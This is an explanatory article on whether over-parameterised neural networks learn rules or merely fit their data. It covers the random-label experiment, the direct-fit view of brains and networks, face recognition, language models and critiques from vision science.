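# Direct-fit learning in over-parameterised neural networks, and its critics

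## What it means for a network to fit its data

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through many simple calculations. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers in those calculations, adjusting them little by little until the outputs match a collection of examples with known answers. Many networks have more of these numbers than they need to match every example, and neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a network has learned the rule behind the examples or only a very good fit to them. The answer affects whether anyone can examine a trained network and work out how it produces its outputs.

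### Units, weights and training

The basic part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight and adds up the results. Most units also add a constant. The unit then passes on the sum, though in the most common design it passes on zero if the sum is negative. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Together, the weights and constants are the network's parameters, which training adjusts.

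Take a single unit with two inputs and with weights of 0.5 and 0.25. A training example has the inputs 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 2. The unit's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, which is too low by 1. The loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. Here it can be half the square of the error, which comes to 0.5. Gradient descent, the standard training method, shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For this loss the rule is

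new weight = old weight − step size × error × input,

where the error is the output minus the correct answer, here −1. With a step size of 0.1 the weights become 0.6 and 0.45. The second weight moves twice as far because its input was twice as large, so it had more influence on the output. The new output is 1.5 and the loss has dropped to 0.125. Each further step on this example halves the remaining error, and the weights approach 0.7 and 0.65.

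In a real network this happens to millions of weights at once. Backpropagation works back through the layers from the output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Since a step that reduces the loss on one example may increase it on another, training takes small steps and goes through all the examples many times, usually a few at a time (hence "stochastic" gradient descent).

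The toy unit has two weights and only one example to match, so it is over-parameterised, meaning that it has more adjustable numbers than it needs to fit every training example. Weights of 2 and 0 fit the example perfectly, and so do weights of 0 and 1. But for a new input of 2 and 1, the first pair yields 4, the second yields 1, and the pair that gradient descent found yields 2.05. Fitting the training example doesn't determine which pair to use, so a good answer to a new case must depend on something else. The rest of the subject is concerned with this difficulty.

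### Underfitting, overfitting and the textbook expectation

Generalisation is success on new cases from the same source. To measure it, researchers hold back some examples as a test set and compare the error on those with the error on the training data.

A model that is too rigid underfits. For example, a straight line drawn through points that lie on a curve will be wrong about both old and new points. A model that is too flexible can overfit, capturing chance features of the sample along with the pattern. In the usual illustration, found in Boston University's course notes *Generalization*, a third-order polynomial, a curve with four adjustable coefficients, follows the data well. A ninth-order polynomial reduces the training error to zero but is a worse model.

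The mathematics behind the illustration is statistical learning theory, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out for philosophers. Its central notion is capacity, which is roughly how flexible a whole class of models is in fitting any data that might turn up. If the capacity is small and the sample large enough, then very probably every model in the class has a training error close to its true error, so the model that does best in training can be trusted on new cases. If the class can fit any data, some model in it will match the sample by luck, so a perfect training score is little evidence that a model will do well on new cases. Capacity often grows with the number of parameters, but the family of sine curves has infinite capacity with only one parameter, the frequency.

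This led to the expectation that a model with too many parameters will generalise badly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook as saying that a model with zero training error is overfit and "will typically generalize poorly". That warning was a rule drawn from experience, and the related mathematics does not prove it. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a guarantee that holds whatever the source of the data requires low capacity, but a model may do well without a guarantee.

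### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) challenged the expectation that training would stall on random labels, which have no relationship to the images for a network to learn. They took a standard collection of labelled images and replaced every label with one drawn at random, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained the same networks on the true and the random labels, with the same settings.

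Most of the runs used CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The networks were small versions of two image recognisers, Inception and Alexnet, and two plainer networks, one with a single hidden layer of 512 units and one with three such layers. They had between 24 and 35 parameters for every training image. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 10. All explicit regularisation, meaning anything in training that favours smoother, smaller or simpler solutions, was switched off.

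| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation (a rescaling step between layers) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
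| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Training took only a small constant factor longer with random labels. The networks also fitted images whose pixels the experimenters had scrambled or replaced with noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained with true labels reached 99.53 per cent accuracy on the training images and 59.80 per cent on the test images. When trained with random labels, it still reached 95.20 per cent on the training images, but only 0.11 per cent on the test images, which is chance level.

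Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any set of answers to n examples, where d is the number of values in each input. For their cropped version of CIFAR10, this comes to 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as their smallest network had. Their experiment showed that ordinary gradient descent finds suitable weights, whereas the proof establishes only that such weights exist.

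Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label experiment rules out the view that a big network is less flexible than it looks because gradient descent reaches only a small and simple part of what the network could express. If the reachable part were simple, training error would stay close to test error. Training error would then have to be high on random labels, where test error has to be high, but it was practically zero. So even counting only what gradient descent can reach, these networks have enough capacity to store the whole training set, and yet they generalise when trained on true labels. Capacity alone cannot explain why they generalise with true labels but not with random ones, since it was the same in both runs.

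Neither a perfect fit to the training data nor a parameter count predicts how well a network will do on new images. In the true-label columns, all five networks fit the training data perfectly, but their test scores range from about 50 to about 86 per cent. The network with the most parameters has one of the two lowest test scores.

Explicit regularisation helped modestly. Inception scored 89.05 per cent on the test images when trained with randomly cropped images and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75 per cent without them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such techniques are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation, and looked for a tendency in gradient descent itself to reach certain solutions. In linear models, gradient descent started from zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the data. Had the toy unit above started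 with both weights at zero, it would have settled on 0.4 and 0.8. But a smaller solution did not necessarily generalise better. In a test on handwritten digits with an older method, a preprocessing step cut the error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent while increasing the size of the solution from about 220 to 390.

The result therefore left open why training on true labels finds good solutions. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues republished the paper as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), they judged that a full mathematical account was still missing. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, finds the result less puzzling. The paper reproduces it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than current networks, and argues that it challenges only theories that penalise the size of the whole class of possible solutions.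 Other long-standing theorems apply to the particular solution that training found, and give a better guarantee the further it can be compressed.

The experiment shows that a network can memorise when the labels contain no pattern to learn, but not that networks memorise when the labels are true. Some of the evidence suggests a mixture of learning patterns and memorising. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks fitted all of them and still did better than chance on new images, so they had learned the remaining pattern while memorising the noise. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, cites work in which networks fit the correctly labelled examples first and the mislabelled ones later. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová,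 2026) gives the example of English verbs, where a language model has to extend "jump, jumped" to new verbs and also store "go, went". The paper analyses a case where a fixed rule sets most labels and the rest are random, and finds that a learner with enough spare capacity can recover the rule and retain the exceptions. It may therefore be wrong to ask whether a network as a whole relies on rules or memory, though the question is still fair for any one thing the network does.

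Belkin and colleagues estimate that an exact fit takes about as many parameters as the number of examples multiplied by the number of classes. The CIFAR10 networks have well over that number. For ImageNet it would be about a billion, more than many image networks had. The 95 per cent reached on random labels suggests, however, that the estimate is a rough guide at best. Wilson notes that many large language models are not over-parameterised, so findings about networks that can store their whole training set may not apply to them.

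### Two meanings of "interpolation"

The word "interpolation" has two meanings in much of the debate about such networks. Belkin and colleagues, like most theorists of learning, say that a network interpolates its training data when it reproduces every training label. In the older and more ordinary sense, interpolation means predicting a new case that lies between known ones, while extrapolation means predicting one that lies beyond them. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, defines this older sense geometrically, so that a new point calls for interpolation if it is a weighted average of the known points, with no negative weights. He allows for a strict form, in which the curve must pass through every data point, and a flexible one, in which it need only pass close by.

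A model can interpolate in either sense without interpolating in the other. A straight line through scattered points may hit none of them and still predict well between them. The ninth-order polynomial hits all of its points, but someone could use it to predict far outside their range. "Exact fit" is the better name for reproducing the training labels, which leaves "interpolation" for prediction between known cases.

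In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) warn against the same confusion of terms. They also argue that when each input consists of more than a hundred numbers, a new case almost never lies between the old ones in the strict geometrical sense. People who credit networks with interpolation usually mean, more loosely, that the new case resembles cases the training data covered densely.

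### What it would be to understand a network

Researchers can inspect every weight in an artificial network and write its training rule on one line, but they may still not understand how the network works. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision in the 1970s, held that one can study any system that processes information at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For a pocket calculator, the problem is addition. The procedure might be to add column by column and carry, in decimal or in binary. The parts are transistors, though they could have been cogwheels. Someone who knew the state of every transistor but had never heard of carrying would know a great deal about the calculator without understanding how it adds.

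In an artificial network, the units and weights usually stand in for the physical level, although strictly they are numbers in a computer's memory. For Inception on CIFAR10, the problem is to sort pictures into ten classes, and anyone can read the 1.6 million parameters. The middle level, the procedure the network uses to sort the pictures, is obscure. The network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels have the same architecture and the same perfect training score, but presumably they reach that score by different procedures. A reader can't identify those procedures from the score or from a list of the weights.

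The dispute is about that middle level. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that brains and artificial networks fit densely sampled data directly, without modelling the rule that produced the data, so searching them for readable rules may mislead researchers. They cite two earlier papers in support. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tried the usual methods of neuroscience on a simple microprocessor, which engineers understand completely, and doubted that those methods would have explained it. Timothy Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued that a trained network may have no short description, and that it makes more sense to study the architecture, objective and learning rule that produced it. Other researchers disagree. They take trained networks apart and report finding procedures in the weights and activity that a person can follow. The two sides differ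 over whether prediction between known cases is enough to account for what networks can do, whether networks ever learn rules, whether the methods for finding such rules give the right answer where it is known, and whether someone who knows how a network was made still needs to look inside.

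## The direct-fit view: fitting the world without learning its rules

Neuroscientists usually study the brain with simplified stimuli. They show an animal bars of light at various angles, or a person a series of still faces, change one property at a time, and look for cells whose activity follows the change. Such findings can explain how the brain works only if it deals with the world through a modest number of factors that a person could name, and Hasson and colleagues doubt that it does. By their count, a cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable connections each, or 300 million in total, and the whole brain has more than 100 trillion. They argue that a system of that size can fit its surroundings directly, as the artificial networks of 2020 did in learning to recognise faces and continue a passage of text.

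### Ideal fit, explosive overfit and direct fit

Suppose some measurements come from a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², with a little noise added. A model with only those three coefficients is an ideal-fit model, because its few parameters capture the rule that generated the data. A straight line underfits. A model with thousands of parameters may swing wildly between measurements, which Hasson and colleagues call explosive overfit. But such a model can also follow the same measurements smoothly if regularisation discourages the swings. They call this direct fit when the data is also densely sampled.

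The models differ in how well they predict new points. The interpolation zone is the region that the training data spans.

| Model | Parameters | New points inside the interpolation zone | New points outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underfit | Too few | Poor | Poor |
| Ideal fit | Few, matching the rule | Good | Good, if the rule still holds there |
| Explosive overfit | Very many, unregularised | Poor | Poor |
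| Direct fit | Very many, regularised | Good | Poor |

The ideal-fit model beats direct fit only in the last column, and only as long as the parabola continues. That column matters most to an experimenter who samples a narrow range and wants to know about everything outside it. Hasson and colleagues think that brains and large networks sample much more widely. If they have already sampled nearly everything they will meet, almost every new case falls inside the zone, and a local method, such as averaging the nearest known cases, is enough. Direct fit may do better there when the irregularities in the data are real, because a model with three coefficients has to treat them as noise. Theorists dispute whether "interpolation" is the right word for what large networks do, but the main claim is that success depends on how much of the world the training data covers.

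### Three demonstrations

To show the difference, Hasson and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with some variation added. All the points had x between −5 and 5. The network took x as input and predicted y through three hidden layers of 300 units. It had 180,600 connection weights, or about 18 for every training point, whereas the sine function needs one parameter. They then tested it on 10,000 new points with x between −15 and 15. Between −5 and 5, the network predicted the new points as well as the true sine function did, but outside that range its predictions bore no useful relation to the wave.

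The next demonstration used time instead of position. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, received 100 successive values of a wave and had to predict the next 100. It trained on waves of 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, excluding exactly 3 and 4. It then continued waves of 3 and 4 cycles per second correctly but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

The rule-based model is plainly better in both cases, but in the last demonstration the direct-fit network does better. Here the data followed a sine wave only between −5 and 5. Further out, up to −15 and 15, they followed a random walk, a path whose steps are set by chance, so no formula simpler than the path itself describes it. The same network that had failed outside its training range was now trained on 30,000 points from the whole range, and it accurately predicted 30,000 new ones. A sine function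 would have been right in the middle third and wrong elsewhere. Hasson and colleagues believe that real faces, scenes and sentences are more like the random walk than the sine wave, because no short formula describes them but they are stable enough to sample.

One could object that the first network did learn the sine function, if only between −5 and 5. They reply that anyone who searched the network for something like a sine would find one, but only because the experimenters had put a sine into the data.

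The demonstrations show that an ordinary network can predict well within the range it was trained on without having the rule, but not that a network never finds a rule. Between −5 and 5, a curve that repeats forever and one that resembles a sine wave only over that range fit the training points equally well, and nothing in the training favoured the repeating one. Hasson and colleagues accept that a different architecture would do better on a particular kind of wave. They doubt that any architecture would remove the problem in general, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

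### What direct fit needs

Over-parameterised networks do not always generalise, as the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues showed. Since only the labels differed between the runs with real and random labels, Hasson and colleagues conclude that whether a network generalises depends on the world it is fitted to. The first of the five requirements they list is that this world be structured. People recognise familiar faces about 97 per cent of the time across different situations and over the years because faces change slowly. If people swapped facial features from time to time, no amount of past experience would help others recognise them.

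The sampling must also be dense and wide. A network trained only on frontal pictures of faces will do badly on profiles, however many pictures it was trained on, because profiles lie outside the interpolation zone along the dimension of viewpoint. The training data must also cover other dimensions, such as lighting, hairstyle and how much of the face is hidden.

Next, the network needs a high-dimensional code, which represents each thing by a pattern over a great many units. Each unit helps represent many things, so researchers will seldom find one with a single clear tuning (a systematic relation between its activity and some property of the input or output). Such a code can hold a lot of information and survives damage. It also gives similar things similar patterns, so the network can treat a new case much as it treats similar cases.

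The objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve, also has to be useful. A network could learn to sort the same face photographs by identity, age, eye color or number of freckles, but few of these skills would help an animal survive. Finally, there must be enough regularisation to prevent explosive overfit. Hasson and colleagues attribute part of the brain's regularisation to the genome, which may very strongly restrict what an animal can learn.

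The requirement of dense sampling is vague about which space has to be sampled. A photograph of 220 by 220 pixels in three colours consists of 145,200 numbers, and no collection of photographs could come close to covering every combination of them. A training set can cover the much smaller range of ways in which real faces vary. The network has to find that smaller space before it can make use of nearness within it, and how it does so is a large part of what needs explaining. Hasson and colleagues say that the task is easier when the space is smooth and has few dimensions, but they treat this as a fact about the world rather than the network.

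### FaceNet and the other-race effect

Their main example on a realistic scale is FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015. It has 22 layers and 140 million parameters, and it turns those 145,200 numbers into just 128, which serve as the coordinates of a point. Training compares three pictures at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. The loss is

loss = the larger of 0 and (D_same − D_other + margin),

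where D_same is the squared distance between the two points for the same person and D_other is the squared distance from one of them to the stranger. If D_same is 0.5, D_other is 0.6 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.1, and training moves the points until the stranger is at least 0.2 further away. Nobody tells the network about noses or cheekbones. After training on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, it could also group pictures of people it had never seen, and it scored between 95 and 99 per cent on standard tests.

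FaceNet had fewer parameters than training pictures, so it probably could not have stored an arbitrary label for every picture. It is therefore doubtful whether it was over-parameterised in the strict sense. Hasson and colleagues seem to use "over-parameterised" for any model with a very large number of parameters.

Hasson and colleagues explain FaceNet's success by its training set, which covered nearly all the ways in which faces differ, so they predict that the same network, trained only on Western faces, would do badly on East Asian ones. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Hasson and colleagues also predict that training on about 5,000 people and a few million pictures, which is closer to a human's experience, would bring the network down to roughly human performance.

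There was already some evidence for the first prediction. Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, trained one copy of a network on white faces only and another on Black faces only. They set each network to wrongly match one in a hundred pairs of different people, then measured the percentage of true matches it recognised. On white faces, the network trained on white faces scored 79.2 per cent and the other 28.9 per cent. On Black faces, they scored 34.3 and 84.3 per cent respectively. The two training sets came from different photograph collections, which may have widened the gap. On white faces from a third collection, gathered from the internet, the network trained on Black faces did only about 22 per cent worse than the one trained on white faces.

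Later work used Asian faces, as the prediction requires. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Reveals the Mechanism*, found that VGG-Face, a network trained mostly on white faces, identified white faces better, and that retraining it with more Asian faces reversed the advantage. The most thorough test is *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, in which Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks on white adult faces only, using 2 to 1,000 people and 1 to 300 pictures of each. The networks then judged whether two new pictures showed the same person. The score was the chance that a network rated a random matching pair as more alike than a random non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained on fewer than ten pictures did about equally well on white and Asian faces, with a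 difference of 0.016. The difference grew with experience and reached 0.175 for those trained on tens of thousands of pictures.

So the prediction holds, though for a different network from FaceNet, and the experiment used at most 1,000 people, fewer than the prediction about human-like performance calls for. As the networks specialised, performance on Asian faces rose slowly while performance on white faces rose fast, so the interpolation zone has no sharp edge. The effect does not favour direct fit over its rivals. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) gives the usual psychological explanation, in which experience tunes perception to the features that best distinguish the faces one sees, and those features suit other faces less well. A network that had learned such features would show the same effect as one that only compared new faces with old ones.

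### Evolution as a model of explanation

Hasson and colleagues use an analogy with evolution to argue that a network can be understood even if it has found no rules. Natural selection has produced eyes, gills and wings without a theory of optics or aerodynamics. It needs only variants, a way to inherit them, a genetic code rich enough to describe very different bodies, an environment that eliminates the unfit, and a great deal of time. Learning has a counterpart to each: dense sampling, connections that retain what has been learned, a high-dimensional neural code, an objective, and many repetitions.

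Hasson and colleagues want neuroscientists to accept the kind of explanation for the brain that evolutionary theory gives for organisms, in which a simple process produces a complicated result. Biologists cannot use the theory to predict what will be alive in a million years or what would live on another planet, and it does not supply a short list of design principles that every organism follows, yet few people conclude that evolution is not understood. Hasson and colleagues also expect animals and neural networks to fail in the same way, since an animal moved out of its niche may die, much as a network fails outside its interpolation zone.

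The analogy with evolution is imperfect, because gradient descent calculates which change to each weight will reduce the loss, while nothing in nature calculates which mutation will help. But the analogy requires only that neither process starts from a description of the solution. The psychologists Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues raise a more serious objection in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022). They think the comparison with evolution counts against treating current networks as models of the brain, because evolution seldom works towards one goal. It modifies what earlier pressures left behind, which is how humans came to stand upright on a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. They also cite simulations in which virtual robots selected only for doing something new ended up walking further than robots selected for walking far. If the path matters this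 much, a network trained from the start to sort pictures may never arrive at the brain's way of seeing. Hasson and colleagues could accept most of this, since they write that brains have many objectives, including balance, reaching and getting on with others, and that most artificial networks lack a body with which to pursue them.

### Glass boxes and by-products

Critics often call large networks black boxes because they give the right answer without any explanation of how. Hasson and colleagues call them "glass boxes" because engineers choose the architecture, the learning rule and the objective, know what data went in, and can read every weight. They argue that people call such a network opaque only because they expected to find rules in it and did not. Researchers disagree about whether knowing how a network was made is enough to understand it.

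They also argue that when researchers find what appears to be a simple, readable variable in a network, "this rule is likely inherent in the training set" and is better evidence about the data than about the network. They see the rule as a by-product of fitting, which the network does not use to extrapolate. For the same reason, they warn against reading too much into FaceNet's 128-number layer. That layer results from everything that went into training, and any order in it probably reflects the order among faces.

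The by-product argument conflates where a rule comes from with whether the network uses it. It is undisputed that a network learns whatever it learns from its data. But a pupil also learns long division from an outside source, and still uses the method. There is good evidence that the sine network did not use the rule, because its predictions went wrong as soon as x left the training range. Another network might use its rule, and a researcher could test this by altering the part that seems to carry the rule and checking whether the output changes as the rule implies. The by-product argument is a reason to run that test before believing that a network uses a rule, but it is not a way to predict the result.

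### What the view leaves out

Hasson and colleagues offer direct fit as an account of what psychologists call System 1, thinking that is fast, automatic and often unconscious, as opposed to the slow, deliberate thinking of System 2. Recognising a face belongs to System 1, and so, they think, does learning the grammar of one's first language. They grant that people also look for general laws, invent mathematics and deal with situations unlike any they have met, and that these abilities "seem out of reach" for direct-fit models. In their view, cognitive science mistakenly treated these abilities, which are the exception, as the pattern for everything the brain does.

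They did not settle where direct fit ends and deliberate reasoning, or System 2, begins. System 2 must somehow arise from the same neurons, but they had no explanation of how. They also noted in 2020 that networks kept acquiring skills once thought to need deliberation, such as translation and calculus, but still failed "miserably" at tasks that required generalising across contexts. Six years later, two of the three co-wrote a paper that lists reasoning among the tasks on which language models match or exceed people. Either deliberate reasoning needs less than they had supposed, or the newer networks do more than direct fit.

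### Language models: conventions instead of rules

*Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) applies the direct-fit view to language, where the case for rules has traditionally been strongest. Hasson and the linguist Adele Goldberg are among the co-authors. Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s, many linguists have described a language as a system of symbolic rules for combining words. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", supposedly because both sentences fill the slots of the same formula, X loves Y. Nastase and colleagues object that what fills the slots matters, as "Tyler loves pancakes" and "Pancakes love Tyler" show.

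A large language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes this through many layers. In each layer, components called attention heads adjust the embedding based on earlier tokens, so "game" gets different numbers in a text about football than in one about poaching. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Sound, grammar, meaning and topic all affect the same list of numbers, and the design does not separate them.

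Such a model can fit patterns too irregular for a simple rule. English speakers say that something made a person happy, sad or worried, and that it drove her crazy, insane or bananas, but not that it drove her sad. The verb "drive" takes only adjectives for losing one's composure. A linguist may look for a principle behind this, but a language model only has to encode which combinations occur. According to Nastase and colleagues, the model treats regular and irregular verbs the same way, rather than learning a rule for regular verbs and a list of exceptions for irregular ones. In the case that Farné and colleagues analysed, a learner could learn both a rule and a list of exceptions.

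One objection is that statistical learning might itself produce rules. English speakers reliably say "the keys to the cabinet were missing", matching the verb to "keys" rather than the nearer word "cabinet", and language models can do this too. Nastase and colleagues answer by distinguishing rules from conventions. They define a rule as a compact symbolic abstraction that extrapolates beyond experience, and a convention as a complex statistical regularity built up through experience. They say that language models learn so many conventions, so densely packed, that the models can handle an unlimited variety of new sentences by interpolating among them.

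How much this settles depends on what counts as a rule. If a model makes verbs agree with their subjects in every new sentence, we can describe it as following a rule or a very dense convention, and its ordinary output won't show which description is right. Better evidence comes from inside the models, where some attention heads seem to do a grammatical job, such as finding the direct object of a verb. Nastase and colleagues cite work showing that these heads are also influenced by how plausible the meaning is, which would not happen if they carried out a purely grammatical operation. This counts against algebraic rules, but it is compatible with a mechanism that follows grammar most of the time and that a person could still describe.

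Another objection, based on Marr's levels, is that the rules may describe the procedure while the network is only the machinery that carries it out. Nastase and colleagues reply that the two accounts differ at every level. In a symbolic theory, the language system's goal is to distil a grammar, and its procedure manipulates discrete symbols. A language model's goal is to produce suitable probabilities for the next token, and its procedure transforms long lists of continuous numbers. The reply is convincing about the goal set in training but less so about the procedure, because operations on continuous numbers can still carry out discrete steps, as voltages do in any digital computer.

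They then argue that the brain uses the same kind of code. Their evidence includes work by Ariel Goldstein, a co-author of the 2020 paper, and colleagues, who recorded electrical activity from people's brains during about 100 hours of natural conversation and tried to predict it from the internal embeddings of Whisper, a network that turns speech into text. The embeddings predicted the activity far better than lists of phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) or parts of speech did. Categories like these could partly be recovered from the embeddings, although nobody had built them in. Nastase and colleagues caution that a good prediction shows that the model and the brain capture some of the same information, but does not by itself show that they use the same method.

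The 2026 paper is more welcoming of interpretability research than its predecessor. It calls efforts to interpret the circuits of language models valuable and reports that a more mechanistic understanding is "already well underway". But it still opposes reading the findings as the rules of traditional linguistics.

### Do children hear enough?

The best-known argument against learning language by fitting alone is the poverty of the stimulus, the claim that what children hear is too limited and ambiguous to determine the grammar they end up with, so some of that grammar must be innate. The usual example is English questions. A child who hears "The man is happy" and "Is the man happy?" could conclude that speakers form the question by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" of the main clause. Both rules work for short sentences, but only the second gives the right question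 for "The man who is tall is happy". If children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules and still choose the right one, something other than the data must guide them. The toy unit in the previous section had the same problem.

Hasson and colleagues reply that the input is richer than it looks. They cite estimates that a child hears several million words a year, and they also count what the child sees and does at the same time. The child gets plenty of correction too, because a learner who predicts the next word finds out a moment later whether the prediction was right. Hasson and colleagues accept that the newborn brain is not a blank slate, since evolution has tuned the body, the senses and the wiring of the brain, and in a sense has trained some of the connections in advance. But they reject built-in knowledge of explicit rules, so they disagree with the followers of Chomsky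 more about what is innate than about whether anything is.

The success of language models supports the direct-fit view less than one might expect, because the models train on far more text than a child hears. GPT-2, the 2019 language model that Hasson and colleagues discuss, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, which is between six and seven billion words at about six characters a word, including spaces. A child who hears five million words a year has heard 50 million by the age of ten, less than a hundredth as many. Nastase and colleagues acknowledge that the gap has widened since, and estimate that a person would need thousands of years to read what newer GPT models trained on. Showing that a model can learn grammar from that much text does not answer an argument about what a child can learn in a few years.

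The relevant evidence therefore comes from small models. Nastase and colleagues cite the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child receives, and the 1,000 First Days Project, which studies early childhood. They report that some skills, including competence in syntax, may be learnable from that amount of input. This cautious claim covers only part of language, but the argument from poverty of the stimulus has mostly relied on that part. They also mention some evidence that patterns people cannot learn are harder for language models too, so the models may share some human preferences even though nobody built a grammar into them.

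Some of the other differences between children and language models favour the model. A language model can use thousands of earlier words verbatim, while a person has to condense each sentence before the next arrives. But children see what people are talking about, ask for things and notice what happens, whereas most language models learn from text alone. Nastase and colleagues concede that even current models learn inefficiently from data, and suspect that giving them bodies, memory systems and social goals would help. If that is right, the child's advantage comes from better data and better objectives, as the direct-fit view implies. If models with all these things still need far more language than children do, the case for innate grammar will be stronger.

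### What prediction scores hide

The other criticism concerns vision, and is that a network doesn't necessarily resemble the brain just because it predicts the brain's activity or people's answers. Bowers and colleagues note that a digital clock predicts a mechanical clock perfectly, though the two have nothing in common inside. They contrast two ways of comparing networks with people. One is to show both a large, varied set of pictures and calculate a single score for how well the network predicts human answers or brain recordings. Brain-Score, a public ranking of more than 200 networks at the time, uses this method. The other is to run a controlled experiment, which changes one property of a picture to see whether that property matters.

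An experiment with altered photographs shows how this can happen with networks. Researchers added small patches of pixels whose position or colour indicated what each photograph showed. The networks learned to classify the photographs by the patches and ignored the objects, even when the patch was a single pixel that people could hardly see. Marin Dujmović and colleagues then compared such a network with recordings from the part of a macaque's brain that responds to objects, checking whether pictures that produced similar activity in one also did so in the other. When the patches were suitably placed, the network that relied on them matched the monkey's brain as well as networks that had learned from ordinary photographs. The scores can also be unstable. One network ranked in the top ten for predicting activity in an early visual area on one set of recordings and below 110th on another.

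Controlled experiments show differences between people and networks that are lost in such average scores. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, people saw a cat. A standard network classified it as an elephant with 64 per cent confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. In another experiment, people learned a set of simple line figures. They readily noticed when a line moved from above its neighbour to below it, but often missed larger changes that kept such relations intact. Networks were insensitive to these relations, even after training designed to teach the relations.

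These findings support the direct-fit view of artificial networks but weaken its claim that brains work in the same way. A network that classifies by texture, or by a stray pixel, has fitted whatever separates the classes in its training data without learning what a cat is. Hardly anyone has seen a cat with an elephant's skin, so a picture of one lies outside the interpolation zone for people too, yet they correctly identify it as a cat.

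Most of the commentators the journal invited replied with some version of the argument that people have had better training than networks. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, accept that networks miss much of what psychologists know about vision, and recommend tasks closer to those vision evolved for, such as understanding a scene and preparing to act. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, also call for better learning algorithms, because they find that networks' strategies differ more from people's as the networks become larger and more accurate. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend large networks as a general framework that can cover many psychological phenomena at once, whereas older models dealt with one at a time.

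One experiment is evidence against the idea that training history explains everything. Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues first trained a network to rely on shape, then froze 49 of its 50 layers and taught it new objects that differed both in shape and in some other feature, such as the colour of one segment. The network relied on the other feature, while people given the same objects relied on shape. In their December 2023 reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and his co-authors nevertheless deny having recommended that anyone abandon neural networks, and list changes to the training data, objectives and architecture as worth pursuing. They object to ruling out other models merely because those models cannot process photographs.

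Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson, who hold the direct-fit view, argue in *Keep it real* (2020) that a result obtained with artificial pictures may not hold anywhere else. For example, cells in the primary visual cortex respond in an orderly way to the angle of an edge when an animal sees isolated edges, but their tuning changes considerably when it sees natural scenes. *Keep it real* still calls experimental manipulation a necessary tool for testing hypotheses, but asks that the hypotheses come from the problems a brain meets outside the laboratory. This position is closer to Bowers's than the tone of the debate suggests. However, the direct-fit claim that brains and networks belong to one family is hard to test if every difference between them can be attributed to the data, the objective or the architecture. To make it testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which changes to a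 network's training should make it recognise the cat.

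## The microprocessor experiment of Jonas and Kording

When neuroscientists conclude from recordings that certain cells compute the direction of a moving edge, they can rarely check this because they have no other way to find out how the brain does it. Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, argues that researchers need the right data to tell whether their methods of analysis are useful, but need to test those methods to tell whether the data is useful. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a 1970s computer chip as if it were an animal's brain, since engineers understand the chip completely and anyone can check the answers.

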